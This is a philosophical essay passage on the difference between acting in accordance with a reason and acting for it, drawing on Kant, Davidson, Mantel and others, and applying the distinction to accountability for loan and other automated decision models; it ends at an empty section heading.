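# Acting for a Reason and Acting in Accordance with Reasons: What Accountability Requires of Machine Decisions

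## Doing what there is reason to do, and doing it for that reason

A person can do what there is good reason to do without doing it for that reason. Mantel (2018), in *Determined by Reasons*, gives the example of Finn, who is watching a horror film with Lisa when a child walks into the room. The film would scare the child, so Finn should turn it off. He does, but only for the fun of annoying Lisa, who wanted to keep watching. Mantel writes that Finn has acted in accordance with the moral reason but has not acted for it.

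Philosophers of action distinguish acting in accordance with a reason (conformity), which means doing what the reason favours on whatever grounds, from acting for a reason, which means doing what it favours because one responds to it. The best-known example of the first without the second is Immanuel Kant's shopkeeper, who charges everyone a fair price because it pays. Philosophers have mostly used the distinction to work out when people deserve moral credit. It now also applies to the computer systems that banks, hospitals and employers use to decide cases or to advise the people who decide them, since such a system can have an excellent record while relying on something nobody would accept as a justification.

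### Three things people call a reason

A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action. That the film will scare the child is a normative reason for Finn to turn it off, even if he never notices the child. Normative reasons can conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a joke that is funny but will embarrass someone. The humour is a reason to tell it, the embarrassment is a reason not to, and whether one ought to tell it depends on whether either reason outweighs the other. An act with a good reason in its favour is therefore right only if the balance of reasons favours it.

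A motivating reason is a consideration that someone takes to count in favor of an action and acts on. Finn's motivating reason for turning off the film was that it would annoy Lisa. An explanatory reason is anything that explains why the action happened, whether or not the person took it to count in favor of the action.

Shakespeare's Othello shows why motivating and explanatory reasons need separate names. Othello kills his wife Desdemona because Iago has convinced him, falsely, that she is unfaithful. No normative reason favours the killing, since she is faithful and it's hard to see how infidelity could favour murder anyway. Othello's motivating reason is Desdemona's supposed infidelity, not his belief in it. The explanatory reason is that he believes she has been unfaithful, which is true even though the belief itself is false. Citing his belief explains the killing without justifying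 it.

In *How many kinds of reasons?*, Alvarez (2009) argues that a reason can favour an action, motivate it or explain it, and that one fact can play all three roles. A drop in temperature can be a reason for a gardener to bring in her tulips and her neighbour's reason for bringing in his. If she leaves hers outside, it also explains why they died. Often, however, the fact that explains what someone does is not their motivating reason. Fred may give a lot of money to charity because he is generous, but his own generosity isn't what he sees in favour of giving. Angie missed a party because she forgot about it, which fully explains her absence, but she had no motivating reason to stay away.

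Philosophers disagree about whether a falsehood, such as Desdemona's infidelity, can be anyone's reason. Alvarez calls it a merely apparent reason, while others say that Othello acted for a reason that was false. The dispute is partly about words, and counting false considerations as motivating reasons makes it simpler to classify mistakes.

### Right and wrong acts, good and bad grounds

Whether an act is right and whether its ground is good are separate questions, so there are four combinations. Three of the human examples in the table come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, including the light switch, which is originally Judith Thomson's. The encyclopedia contrasts the tax imposed for public health with the corrupt one. The loan model, a program that approves or refuses applications, is an invented parallel.

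| Combination | A person | A loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Right act, right ground | A Chancellor taxes sugary drinks because the tax will reduce child obesity | Approves a sound applicant because her income covers the repayments |
| Right act, another ground | A corrupt Chancellor brings in the same tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company | Approves the same applicant because of her postcode |
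| Honest mistake, good ground | Someone comes home and flips the light switch, and by a freak coincidence this badly burns a neighbour | Approves an applicant whose income covers the repayments, days before her employer's unforeseeable collapse |
| Wrong act, bad ground | Othello kills Desdemona because he thinks her unfaithful | Refuses a sound applicant because of her postcode |

Anyone who looks only at results will judge the corrupt Chancellor the same as the honest one. Both brought in a tax that public health favours, and children benefit equally from either. We have to look at their grounds to see that the corrupt Chancellor would have dropped the tax if her husband had worked in sugary fizzy drinks.

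The light switch is the contested entry. If normative reasons are facts that count whether or not anyone notices them, the burn the neighbour will suffer counts against flipping the switch, and one ought not to flip it. Many people find that hard to accept. Some philosophers reply that a fact bears on what you ought to do only if you know it or are in a position to know it. On their view the person at the switch did nothing wrong, so the case belongs in the top row. Others keep both verdicts, holding that the act was wrong given all the facts but fine given what the person knew. Keeping both seems sensible where accountability is at issue, since judgments of merit and culpability fit more naturally with what someone knew. It would be absurd to blame the person at the switch, but the neighbour was still burned and may reasonably want to know what happened.

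### The basis of a decision

The basis of a decision is the set of features of the case on which the output in fact depends. If changing an applicant's postcode, and nothing else, turns a loan model's approval into a refusal, then the postcode is part of the basis. Saying that a decision has a basis doesn't imply that whatever made it has a mind, so one can ask about the basis of a loan model's decisions without settling the hard question of whether the model has motives.

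The same test works on people. Mantel describes a baby who reaches for a knife and an older sibling who takes the knife away. The sibling's motivating reason is that the baby is reaching for it, and that fact is also a normative reason to take it away. But he acts out of envy and would have taken a harmless toy too, so the danger was no part of his basis for acting. Showing that a decision depended on a fact that is a good reason therefore doesn't show that it depended on what makes that fact a reason.

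A basis is one sort of explanatory reason, and explanatory reasons need no agent. As Alvarez observes of such cases, a cold spring can be the reason why the tulips died without being the tulips' reason for anything. But many things that explain an output are not features of the case, such as the engineers' choice of data or the bank's appetite for risk. Alvarez also notes that a "why" question can have several correct answers, depending on what the person asking takes for granted. The tulips died because of the cold, and also because nobody brought them in. If a refused applicant is told that the bank has tightened its lending this month, the answer may be true and still leave her with no idea which facts about her counted.

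The basis of a machine's decision might amount to a motivating reason. In *The Reasons of AI Systems*, Schmidt, Baum and colleagues argue that it can be fitting to explain an AI system's outputs by the system's own practical reasons and reasoning. Their argument starts from the premise that people use these systems because they work so well. They may be right, but even if they are wrong, we can still ask what a given output depended on and whether that was a good basis for it.

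The question is pressing for trained models because nobody writes down the basis for their decisions in advance. In an ordinary program, a person writes the rule, such as refusing any loan whose repayments exceed a third of income. To make a trained model, developers instead collect past cases with the answers they count as correct, such as thousands of old loans and whether each borrower repaid. The model is a mathematical formula with many adjustable numbers, sometimes billions. A training procedure repeatedly runs cases through the model, compares its outputs with the recorded answers, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. Developers then score the model on held-out examples, which are cases they kept out of training, to check that it has learned something more general than the answers to the training cases. Training and testing both measure only agreement with the recorded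 answers, not why those answers are correct. The model may therefore come to rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the correct answer in the data but has nothing to do with why it is correct. If the held-out examples come from the same source, the shortcut works on them too and the score stays high. Chatbots go through more stages of training, beginning with predicting the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing, but the same reservation applies wherever training scores only the answers. A high score is still some evidence of a good basis, since a bad one tends to produce errors somewhere, and the evidence is stronger when the test cases are more varied.

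### What it is to be accountable

Someone is accountable, in the broad sense that matters for decisions about other people, when they are properly open to demands for justification and to blame, sanction or a duty to repair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* credits Gary Watson with distinguishing attributability from a narrower kind of accountability. An act is attributable to someone when it issues from her values and so reveals something morally important about her. Holding her accountable also involves making demands of her and responding adversely when she fails to meet them, which raises questions of fairness. If someone grew up in squalor that made it overwhelmingly hard to respect decent standards, a cruel act may be attributable to her, but there is still a case for blaming her less.

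Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, added answerability, which is openness to assessment of the reasons one takes to justify what one did. He contrasts this with accountability using the example of a married couple. Every year George gives Martha carnations, her least favourite flowers, despite her hints. She is quietly disappointed each time, and in this she holds him answerable. In another version, she finds proof of his several affairs and holds him accountable by swinging a golf club at him.

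Smith's *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2012), a reply to Shoemaker, denies that these are different kinds of responsibility. Suppose Martha loses patience and tells George, with resentment, that she can't stand the carnations. Nothing about George or his conduct has changed, so her reaction can't have moved him from one kind of responsibility to another. The affairs are simply a worse failing than the carnations. Smith holds that all moral responsibility is answerability: a person is responsible for whatever she could in principle be asked to justify. A man isn't responsible for his height, because nobody can sensibly ask him to justify it, only to explain it.

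Smith seems to have the better argument about George, but the remark about height matters more for machines. A printout of the features that drove a model's output explains the decision, but to answer for it, someone has to say why those features were good grounds for it. She also has to give the reasons she actually acted on, because a justification she thought up afterwards would leave open why she decided as she did.

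Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), also holds that to answer for one's conduct is to explain one's motivation and the good one saw in acting that way, and that pointing to neurological causes is not enough. He disagrees with Smith and Shoemaker about who owes an answer. His test case is Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Most answerability theorists would say the driver is not answerable, because the accident reflects no judgment of his. Kiener holds that he is, because he caused a harm of a kind that drivers have an obligation to guard against. The child's parents may demand an answer from him, even if he can only say that he did his best and failed. He may then escape blame by showing that he took due care. If Kiener is right, someone can owe an answer without deserving blame, which bears on the worry about responsibility gaps, harms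 that seem to call for blame although nobody meets the conditions for it.

How much the grounds of a decision matter probably depends on what one wants to know. They matter for praise. Cunningham, in *Susanne Mantel's Determined by Reasons*, describes Cassidy, who has promised to meet a friend for lunch and goes. She merits praise for going if she goes because she promised, but not if she goes simply because she's hungry. Grounds seem, at least at first sight, not to matter for permissibility, since it would be odd to tell hungry Cassidy that she ought to have stayed at home, or Finn that he should have left the film running. They matter for trust because trust concerns future cases. Hungry Cassidy will miss the lunch on the day she has had a late breakfast, and this matters to her friend whatever anyone thinks of Cassidy's character. For liability, it depends on the law. Under strict liability,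 a person may have to pay compensation merely for having done a certain act, whatever his state of mind, whereas under laws against discrimination grounds often matter a great deal.

When an AI system decides a case, or advises the person who decides it, does accountability require only that the decision conform to the normative reasons that bear on the case, or also that it be based on those reasons? If it must be based on them, is it enough that the system's output is based on them, or must the deployer (the person or organisation that put the system to use) be able to give them as its own reasons?

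## Kant: acting from duty and acting in conformity with duty

For Kant, a person acts from duty when she does what duty requires because duty requires it. If she does the same thing for another reason, she acts merely in conformity with duty. In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant holds that only acting from duty has moral worth, the credit a person deserves for doing the right thing. He supports this with four cases, each of which separates duty from a different motive that could be mistaken for it.

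### The shopkeeper and three harder cases

Kant's shopkeeper charges everybody the same price, so a child pays no more than anyone else. Kant says that where trade is brisk, a prudent shopkeeper doesn't overcharge, because his own advantage requires fair dealing. There's no reason to suppose that he also loves his customers. Kant treats this as the easy case, since few people would confuse prudence with honesty once they knew the facts.

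It is harder to tell whether people act from duty when they also want to do the dutiful thing for its own sake. Kant thinks staying alive is a duty, but nearly everyone wants to stay alive, so the anxious care most people take of themselves shows nothing about their sense of duty. He then imagines someone who has lost all desire to live through grief, and who wishes for death yet preserves his life from duty. Because this person no longer wants to live, only duty can explain what he does.

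The philanthropist is a more troubling example because his ordinary motive is attractive. He delights in other people's happiness and helps them for that reason, without vanity or self-interest. Kant says his conduct deserves praise and encouragement but not esteem. He then imagines that the man's own sorrow has deadened his sympathy, but that he still helps others from duty. Kant says his action now has moral worth for the first time. He also describes a man who is cold by temperament but helps from duty, and finds the highest worth of character in him.

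The last case, a man with gout, gets less attention. Kant thinks we have at least an indirect duty to secure our own happiness, because misery tempts people to do wrong. Everyone also wants to be happy, but happiness is a vague sum of satisfactions, and a definite pleasure can outweigh it. The man may choose to enjoy what tastes good and put up with the pain, reckoning that he might never get the health he would be waiting for. His desire for happiness then no longer moves him to look after his health, but he still has a duty to do so. If he acts from that duty, his conduct has moral worth, although a more far-sighted man might do the same out of self-interest.

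### Contingent and precarious

In the preface to the *Groundwork*, Kant says that when an action conforms to the moral law without being done for its sake, the conformity is "only contingent and precarious", because a non-moral ground will sometimes produce lawful actions but more often unlawful ones.

Simmons (1989) points out in *Kant on Moral Worth* that overcharging is bad for business only while there is competition, and that once the shopkeeper has cornered the market, the same desire for profit may lead her to cheat. Her maxim (the principle she acts on) was always something like "I shall do whatever is profitable", not "I shall always be honest", though for a while the two had the same results.

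Still, "more often" looks too strong. A shopkeeper in a competitive town might charge fair prices all her life out of self-interest. Barbara Herman addressed this in her 1981 article on the motive of duty, which Samuel Kahn quotes at length in *Non-accidental rightness and the guise of the objectively good*. She grants that non-moral motives may lead to dutiful actions as regularly as you like, but objects that these actions come from "a fortuitous alignment of motives and circumstances". A person who helps because she likes helping may also help a thief, since her liking for it doesn't depend on whether the help is right.

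On this account, a link can be contingent and still be reliable. The market may hold the shopkeeper to fair prices very reliably, but she still does not care what makes them fair. Her customers are no worse off for this as long as the market stays competitive.

Herman concludes that when someone acts from duty, it is no accident that she acts rightly. Kahn objects that, on this view, no one could act from duty and get it wrong. But people do make sincere mistakes about what duty requires. On Kahn's reading of Kant, someone who has taken due care and still acts wrongly has done all that morality can ask of her. That seems right, and it means that a good motive doesn't guarantee a right act.

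### When two motives would each have been enough

People often have more than one motive. A shopkeeper might keep fair prices both because it is honest and because it is profitable, when either motive alone would have been enough. Philosophers call such an action overdetermined, and Kant doesn't say directly whether it has moral worth.

In 1979 Richard Henson offered two models of moral worth, which Banham (2011) sets out in *Richard Henson and Kant on Moral Worth*. On the fitness-report model, an act has moral worth if respect for duty was present and would have sufficed alone, whatever other motives the person had. To call the act worthy is then to say that she was in good moral condition at the time. On the battle model, an act has worth only if duty was the sole motive, and the worth marks a victory over temptation or indifference. The act of the shopkeeper with two motives has worth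 only on the first model. Henson thought the example of the grieving philanthropist supported the battle model, since Kant finds worth in his help only after his sympathy has gone.

Herman replied that duty has to be the motive on which the person acts, and that it isn't enough for the motive to be present and strong enough. In Kahn's account of her view, the shopkeeper may know that honesty is profitable, and may be glad of it, as long as profit isn't her reason for choosing it. Herman also treated duty as a limiting condition. Going for a walk is merely permissible, so nobody can do it from duty, but a person committed to duty would give up the walk if it turned out to be wrong. This commitment doesn't give the walk moral worth, but it explains how someone can do most things for ordinary reasons and still be a good person.

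Simmons thinks that Henson and Herman both go wrong by treating duty as a motive that can be stronger or weaker than other motives. His argument against Henson is especially good. The shopkeeper would still charge fairly without the profit motive, so her sense of duty is sufficient in Henson's sense. But if cheating paid, she might well cheat, because all along she was acting on the maxim "I shall always act honestly, except when the profit motive says not to".

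Ferguson, in *Kant on Duty in the Groundwork*, reports Noa Latham's objection to Herman that we can't make sense of a person having several motives for an action while only one of them moves her. One answer is to look at what she would have done in other circumstances. Willaschek (1997), in *Why the Doctrine of Right does not belong in the Metaphysics of Morals*, says duty is a sufficient motive, even alongside others, if and only if the person would have obeyed the law had her inclinations been against it. He thinks this is true because of her settled maxim of always acting lawfully, not the strength of her feelings at that moment.

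Even Willaschek's test doesn't settle which motive produced the action. Simmons describes a parent who feeds her child from love but would have done so from duty if the love had failed. The parent passes the test, but on Simmons's view love brings about the action, so the moral worth belongs to the parent and not to the act.

The same difficulty arises when someone looks for the basis of a machine's decision by changing one feature at a time. Suppose a loan model would approve an applicant on her income alone, and also on her postcode alone. Changing her postcode doesn't change the decision, so the postcode appears not to matter. Yet because of that postcode, the model would also approve a neighbour who can't afford the repayments.

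### Is sympathy worthless?

Friedrich Schiller made the most famous complaint about Kant's view of duty in a joke. A man worries that he isn't virtuous because he enjoys helping his friends, and is advised to despise them and then do his duty with aversion.

Henson pointed out that the joke depends on two claims, that a cooperating inclination cancels an act's moral worth and that it is a moral defect to do one's duty without moral worth. He found only the first claim in the *Groundwork*, so on his reading it gives nobody a duty to seek out grief in order to help people joylessly. He found only the second in Kant's later Doctrine of Virtue. He therefore thought the two works were inconsistent, and attributed this to Kant's not having paid enough attention to overdetermined action. Simmons adds that for Kant a heart that is happy in doing its duty is a mark of genuine virtue.

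These replies show that Kant didn't want people to be miserable, but they don't fully answer the complaint that an act done from kindness gets no esteem. Kant treats sympathy like the desire for honour because each leads to the right act only by chance. This is hard to accept, because another person's distress is surely part of what makes helping her right. The sympathetic man, unlike the shopkeeper, is at least responding to something relevant, and many present-day philosophers would give him credit for that.

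### Motives that nobody can see

The other standard objection is that Kant makes moral worth depend on something nobody can check. Kant agrees, saying in the *Groundwork* that it is absolutely impossible to establish with certainty, from experience, even one case in which someone acted purely from duty. Even if we examine ourselves as hard as we can and find no other motive strong enough to explain a great sacrifice, some hidden impulse of self-love may have been the real cause. He adds that when we look closely at what people do, we keep finding "the dear self".

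Kant replies that morality concerns what ought to happen, whatever in fact happens. We can demand pure honesty in friendship from everyone, even if there has never been an honest friend. This protects the standard, but we still can't apply it with confidence to anyone, including ourselves. Willaschek explains that to know I act from duty, I would have to know what I would do under hardships worse than any I have met, and I can't know that by looking inward alone.

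Commanding a motive raises a further problem. Suppose a law commands me to do something and to do it from duty, and I obey both parts because I am afraid of hell. Then I haven't acted from duty. Adding a command to obey the first one from duty doesn't help, because I could obey that from fear too, and so on without end. If the law instead concerns my ultimate motive, Willaschek argues, only people who already act from duty can obey it. He finds Kant's solution in the Doctrine of Virtue. Because people can't see into the depths of their own hearts, ethics requires them only to strive to make the thought of duty a sufficient motive. So even ethics, which is concerned with motives, can't straightforwardly require someone to have the right one on a given occasion.

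### What other people may enforce

Kant's later work gives mere conformity with duty a very large role, though readers who know only the *Groundwork* often think he had little use for it. In *General Introduction to the Metaphysic of Morals* (1797), he says that all lawgiving has two elements, a law that makes some action a duty and a motive for doing it. Ethical lawgiving makes duty itself the motive. Juridical lawgiving, the kind that states engage in, leaves the motive out of the law and so allows motives other than duty. It draws these mainly from people's aversions, because its purpose is to compel. An action has what Kant calls legality when it agrees with the law, whatever the motive. It has morality when the idea of duty is also the motive.

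In *General Divisions of the Metaphysic of Morals*, Kant distinguishes duties of right, which an external lawgiver can impose, from duties of virtue, which concern the ends a person adopts and which no such lawgiver can impose. Keeping a contract is a duty of right, so others may force you to keep it. If you keep it only because you fear the court, you have done everything the law requires. Ethics adds that you should keep it even when nobody can make you.

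The distinction is less clear than this suggests. Willaschek notes that motivation often does matter in law, and that Kant implicitly admits this by mentioning maxims in his basic principle of right. Willaschek also argues that Kant should have kept right out of his system of morals altogether. But whether or not right belongs in that system, a person can do what right requires without acting from duty.

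Kant argues in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) that a state can make people conform to its laws without relying on good motives. Even "a nation of devils" could establish a state, he says, if only they possessed understanding, though many people think that a republic would need to be a state of angels. Each devil needs general laws to survive but secretly wants to exempt himself from them. The task is to arrange the constitution so that their selfish aims check one another and their public conduct is the same as if they had no such aims. This arrangement forces a person to be a good citizen even if he isn't morally good. Kant thinks that actual states already show this to some extent, and that we should expect a good constitution to lead to good moral education, not the other way round.

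The market has a similar effect on the shopkeeper, on a smaller scale. Her honesty depends on circumstances, so a town that can't reform her character can try to preserve them by protecting competition and inspecting the scales. This makes her conformity with duty less precarious, though still contingent.

A good record doesn't show that anyone has made such an arrangement. In the same work, Kant says that good government under one ruler proves nothing about the system. He asks who ruled better than the Roman emperors Titus and Marcus Aurelius, then notes that Titus left the throne to Domitian and Marcus Aurelius left it to Commodus. People knew early on that both successors were unfit, and Kant says a good constitution would have kept them out.

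For accountability, this means that others may compel a person to conform to what right requires, while her motive affects the moral worth of what she did. On this view, a bank that lends fairly only because it fears a fine has met its enforceable duty, and applicants can't demand that it also care about fairness. But Kant's solution for a nation of devils works because devils have understanding and something to lose. A loan model loses nothing when it refuses the wrong person, so the threat of a fine has to reach the people who built it or use it.

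## What it takes to act for a reason

Kant's shopkeeper charges fair prices only because they are profitable, though she knows they are also honest. Something must make profit the reason she acts on and honesty merely a reason she has. Donald Davidson proposed in a 1963 paper, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), that a person's reason for acting is a cause of the action. Most later discussion, including by his critics, starts from that paper.

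### Davidson's argument

Davidson was arguing against philosophers influenced by Ludwig Wittgenstein. They held that reasons don't explain actions in the way causes do. Alvarez, in *Agents, Actions and Reasons*, describes how Elizabeth Anscombe distinguished reasons from mental causes. If you jump because a face at the window frightened you, seeing the face is a mental cause of the jump. If you jump to reach a book on a shelf, you have a reason, and Anscombe thought it a mistake to call that reason a cause too. On this view, giving a reason means redescribing the action in a way that makes sense of it. For example, we understand why a driver raised his arm when we learn that he was signalling.

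Davidson accepted part of this. He held that a reason explains an action only if it shows us something the agent saw, or thought he saw, in the action. He analysed such a reason as a pro attitude paired with a belief. A pro attitude is any want, urge, principle or sense of duty that inclines someone towards actions of a certain kind, and the belief is that this action is of that kind. A cook who adds sage to a stew wants the stew to taste better and believes that sage will improve it. The pair explains an action only under some descriptions. A man who flips a switch because he wants light may also, without knowing it, alert a prowler. Davidson counts this as one action, but the man's wish for light explains why he flipped the switch, not why he alerted the prowler.

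An action can make sense in light of a reason that had nothing to do with why it was done. Suppose a driver approaching a turn knows that he ought to signal, knows how, and raises his arm. He had a reason to raise it, but he may have raised it only to wave to a friend. If signaling was his reason, then he raised his arm because he had that reason, and Davidson's challenge was to say what this "because" could mean if not that the reason caused the action. Replying that the reason fits the action into a larger pattern doesn't meet the challenge, because the reason and the action are both present whether or not he acted on the reason.

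This challenge is not quite a proof, since someone might yet find another meaning for "because". It may also support less than Davidson concluded. According to Alvarez, Jennifer Hornsby thinks his arguments show only that explaining actions by reasons is causal explanation, not that the reasons themselves are causes. The difference matters because Davidson took reasons to be mental states, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as now a minority view. Those who think Othello's reason was what he believed, not his believing it, can still say that his believing it caused him to act.

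Causal accounts also face a difficulty about the brain. Events in the nerves seem to be enough to move an arm. If the driver's reason is something in addition to those events, his arm's movement has two sufficient causes every time he signals, which most philosophers find very hard to believe. If the reason just is those events, it is unclear why the fact that it is a reason should affect what the arm does. Davidson denied that this was a problem, and some philosophers attribute it to the ambition to reduce mental explanation to physical explanation, not to the causal theory.

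### Causes that work in the wrong way

Davidson himself pointed out a worse problem, which is that a reason can cause the result it favours without the person acting for that reason. In an example he takes from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at someone and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the intended victim to death. The gunman's wish to kill led to the death, yet it's doubtful that he killed the victim intentionally. David Armstrong suggested that the chain of events has to follow, at least roughly, the course the agent had in mind, and the gunman had planned to kill with a bullet, not a stampede.

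That may deal with what happens after the shot, but things can also go wrong inside the agent before he does anything. Davidson imagines a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that he lets go. His want and his belief have caused what would satisfy the want, but he never chose to let go.

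An obvious fix is to require that the climber's want and belief first make him want to let go. Davidson saw that this only moves the problem, because we would still have to say how they produced the second want and how that want loosened his grip, since it might also unnerve him. He wrote that he despaired of spelling out the way in which attitudes must cause actions. He kept the causal theory and gave up only on defining the right sort of cause. This leaves a gap in the theory, since "caused in the right way" means little more than "caused in whatever way makes it acting for a reason". But the argument about the driver still stands, and anyone who leaves causes out of the account has to answer it in some other way.

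### Mantel's three competences

Mantel tries to solve this problem with dispositions. A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way in certain conditions, as a fragile cup tends to break when it falls. The account relies on the fact that a disposition can help to cause an event that doesn't manifest it. A cup that falls and breaks manifests its fragility. If a collector who can't bear fragile things throws the cup into a furnace, its fragility helps to cause its destruction, but the melting doesn't manifest that fragility. Similarly, the climber's slackening hand manifests his nerves, not his ability to do what he has decided to do.

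Mantel, in *Three cheers for dispositions*, gives the example of Jill, who calls a doctor for the reason that Kate is injured. To act for this reason, Jill must believe that Kate is injured, want to call a doctor, and call one. Mantel also requires an ability at each step. Epistemic competence is the ability to form beliefs that match the facts, so a lucky guess about Kate wouldn't be enough. Volitional competence is the ability to be moved by such a belief to do what the fact favours. Executional competence is the ability to do what one is moved to do, which Jill shows by getting through to a doctor. Her call must manifest all three abilities together, because she could have them and still call only because she fancies the doctor.

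Mantel's cases show why the middle step needs care. In Angry Bob, an earthquake has buried Bob under his house, and he can save his life only by screaming. Believing this makes him wonder whether his life is worth saving, which reminds him of a failed job interview where an amateur got the job. The memory makes him so angry that he wants to scream, and he does. Bob's belief is true, it causes the scream, and the fact he believes favours screaming. Unlike the climber, he also does what he wants to do. But any thought that reminded him of the interview would have had the same effect. His belief causes the scream without its content mattering, so the scream doesn't manifest volitional competence.

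In Bicycle, the content does matter. It is Bill's birthday, which is a reason for his friend Anna to give him a present. Anna is thinking only about how to get money for a new bicycle. Bill is stingy except on his birthday, and even then he is generous only to people who give him presents, so Anna gives him one in order to borrow from him. Mantel concludes that Anna acts in accordance with the reason but not for it, because she doesn't respond to its normative force, meaning whatever it is about a friend's birthday that favours giving him something.

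Anna's motive is harder to detect than that of the envious brother, who would have taken a harmless toy from the baby as readily as the knife. On another day Anna would keep her money, as a good friend might. Her decision does depend on its being Bill's birthday, so the birthday is part of its basis. To reveal her motive, we would have to suppose that Bill was as stingy on his birthday as on any other day, in which case she would give him nothing.

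Philosophers disagree about what Anna lacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a similar case from Julia Markovits, in which someone runs into a burning house to save a child because he expects praise and a reward. Markovits and Nomy Arpaly think he lacks the right desire, such as wanting the child to be safe for the child's own sake. Errol Lord thinks he lacks a kind of knowledge, perhaps knowing how to treat the child's danger as a reason. Mantel allows for more than one way of acting for a reason. People can reflect, conclude that they ought to act, and act on that conclusion, or they can have inclinations that reliably lead them to do what the reasons favour without ever thinking about reasons.

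Reliability can't be enough, though. A shopkeeper might be so anxious to seem virtuous that he trains himself to do whatever the moral reasons favour whenever he notices them. If this counts as volitional competence, he acts for moral reasons, which seems false. If it doesn't, he differs from an honest shopkeeper in what he ultimately cares about, and we still need an account of that.

### Does it take a disposition?

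Mantel's demand for a disposition is also hard to reconcile with cases in which people change. Suppose a landlord has evicted late payers for twenty years without a qualm. One morning he sees a tenant's small son packing toys into a bin bag, realizes the family has nowhere to go, and tears up the notice for that reason. Critics doubt that he must already have been disposed to do this. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews asks whether someone couldn't act for a reason just once, without being at all disposed to do so again.

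Mantel replies that such a person may have had the disposition all along, while stronger ones suppressed it. That is probably true of some landlords, but it would mean that this one had discovered something about himself, and he seems instead to have discovered something about his tenants. A better reply is that dispositions can be new and short-lived. Water, for example, becomes brittle when it freezes and stops being brittle when it melts. The landlord may acquire the disposition when he sees the boy and manifest it at once. If he lacked it even then, so that an identical family next door would not have moved him, one would start to doubt that this family's plight was what moved him.

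The reviewer's other complaint is harder to answer. Saying that to act for a reason is to manifest a disposition to do what reasons favour doesn't tell us much, because the disposition is too close to what it is supposed to explain. A theory built only from beliefs and desires would tell us more if it worked, because beliefs and desires do many other things besides produce actions. Mantel's account does at least identify where each case goes wrong. The climber fails in the step from wanting to doing, and Bob and Anna fail in the step from believing to wanting.

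Mantel's account may also be more causal than she would like. She says it isn't causal, because a reliable sign of a condition can trigger an ability that tracks the condition. A sign that Jill has the belief could therefore trigger the ability in place of the belief itself. Cunningham objects with the case of Cassidy, who is so ashamed of having broken promises that she represses her beliefs about new ones. Her analyst has told her that her right eye twitches whenever she has such a belief. She promises to meet a friend for lunch, feels the twitch, sees the date in her diary, works out that she must believe she promised, and goes. Mantel's account allows that Cassidy goes for the reason that she promised. Cunningham doubts this, since acting for a reason seems to require being able to reason from it, and Cassidy can't reason from a belief she has repressed.

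The case is strange, because anybody who worked out that much would normally just conclude that she had promised. But Cunningham seems right that the belief itself has to trigger the motive, and once Mantel accepts that, she loses her ground for denying that the account is causal. More recently, Kearl's *What we know when we act* (2023) tries to combine causes and abilities, suggesting that a kind of knowledge that constitutes an ability can help explain what it is for reasons to cause behaviour non-deviantly.

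### Does one have to know the fact?

People can't act for a reason they are wholly unaware of. Alvarez (2016), in *Reasons for action, acting for reasons, and rationality*, says that they must stand in some epistemic relation to it, such as believing, knowing or accepting it. If so, there may be reasons that some people can conform to but can't act for. Mark Schroeder's example is Nate, who loves successful surprise parties and hates unsuccessful ones. A party waiting at his house seems to be a reason for him to go home, but he can't go home for that reason, because if he knew about the party it wouldn't be a surprise. Some philosophers conclude that the party isn't a reason for Nate to go home, though it makes it good that he goes.

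For a person to act for a normative reason, the belief must also be true. A doctor who treats a patient because of a mislabelled blood test may do everything a competent doctor would do, but the patient doesn't have the disease, so the disease can't be the reason for treating her. Alvarez treats false considerations as only apparent reasons and compares them to a forged painting. They are not reasons, just as a fake Chagall is not a Chagall.

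John Hyman, Hornsby and others go further and say that a person must know a fact to be guided by it. If someone bets heavily on a hunch that Pegasus will win the Grand National, and Pegasus wins, the fact that Pegasus would win didn't guide her. Even a true belief based on good evidence may not be enough. Suppose a man glances at a clock that shows five and leaves for his appointment. It is five, but the clock has stopped. He has good grounds for his belief, but the fact that it is five didn't guide him.

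Dustin Locke uses a different case to argue that knowledge isn't needed. A man is driving through countryside full of fake barns, façades that look real from the road. By chance he is looking at the only real one. Many philosophers hold that he doesn't know it is a barn, since any of the others would have fooled him. But Locke says that if the man drives towards it, he may well be guided by the fact that it's a barn. In *Knowledge, Explanation, and Motivating Reasons*, he argues that the fact has to help explain what the person does. This accounts well for the clock case, because the fact that it was five o'clock didn't help explain why the man left. He would have left on seeing the same hands at three or at nine.

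*Knowledgeably responding to reasons* defends Hornsby's view against barn cases like Locke's. But the verdict on the driver in fake-barn country is less certain than the verdict on the man with the clock, and Locke's condition accounts for the clock case without requiring us to decide whether the driver knows. Locke's condition is also easier to apply to someone else's decision, because we can often find out whether the decision would have been the same had the facts been different, even when we can't settle what the person knew.

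### Does one have to see it as a reason?

Davidson thought that whenever people act for a reason, there is from their own point of view "something to be said for the action". Philosophers call this the guise of reasons, the idea that to act on a consideration one must take it to favour what one does. It is related to the much older doctrine that whatever we do intentionally, we do because it seems good in some way. Davidson's version is weak, since it requires only that the action appeal to the person in some way. He allows that a man might have a lifelong urge to drink a can of paint, and finally give in to it, without ever believing that it was worth doing.

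The best argument for the guise of reasons is an example from Warren Quinn. A man turns on a radio because he has a brute disposition to do so. He doesn't want music or news. It seems wrong to say that he acts for a reason, because he sees nothing that favours turning it on. An explanation by reasons is supposed to make an action intelligible in a special way, and reporting his disposition doesn't do that.

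Kieran Setiya rejects the view that people who act for a reason must see some good in what they do. He thinks a theory of acting for reasons should mainly explain the peculiar knowledge we have of our own actions, as when you know that you are making tea without having to watch yourself do it, and he argues that we can explain this knowledge without that view. Other critics offer counterexamples, such as someone who kicks a washing machine in a rage while thinking it pointless, and Milton's Satan, who says "evil be thou my good". Defenders reply that kicking the machine might look good for a second to someone who believes it isn't, and that Satan may see a non-moral good in what he knows to be morally bad.

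Neither Quinn nor Setiya has a decisive case, and which of them is right depends partly on what we want a theory of acting for reasons to explain. The example of the radio man is at least good evidence that a tendency to produce certain behaviour isn't enough. It also gives some support to Mantel's critics, since he too manifests a disposition, though not one that tracks any reason.

### Animals and small children

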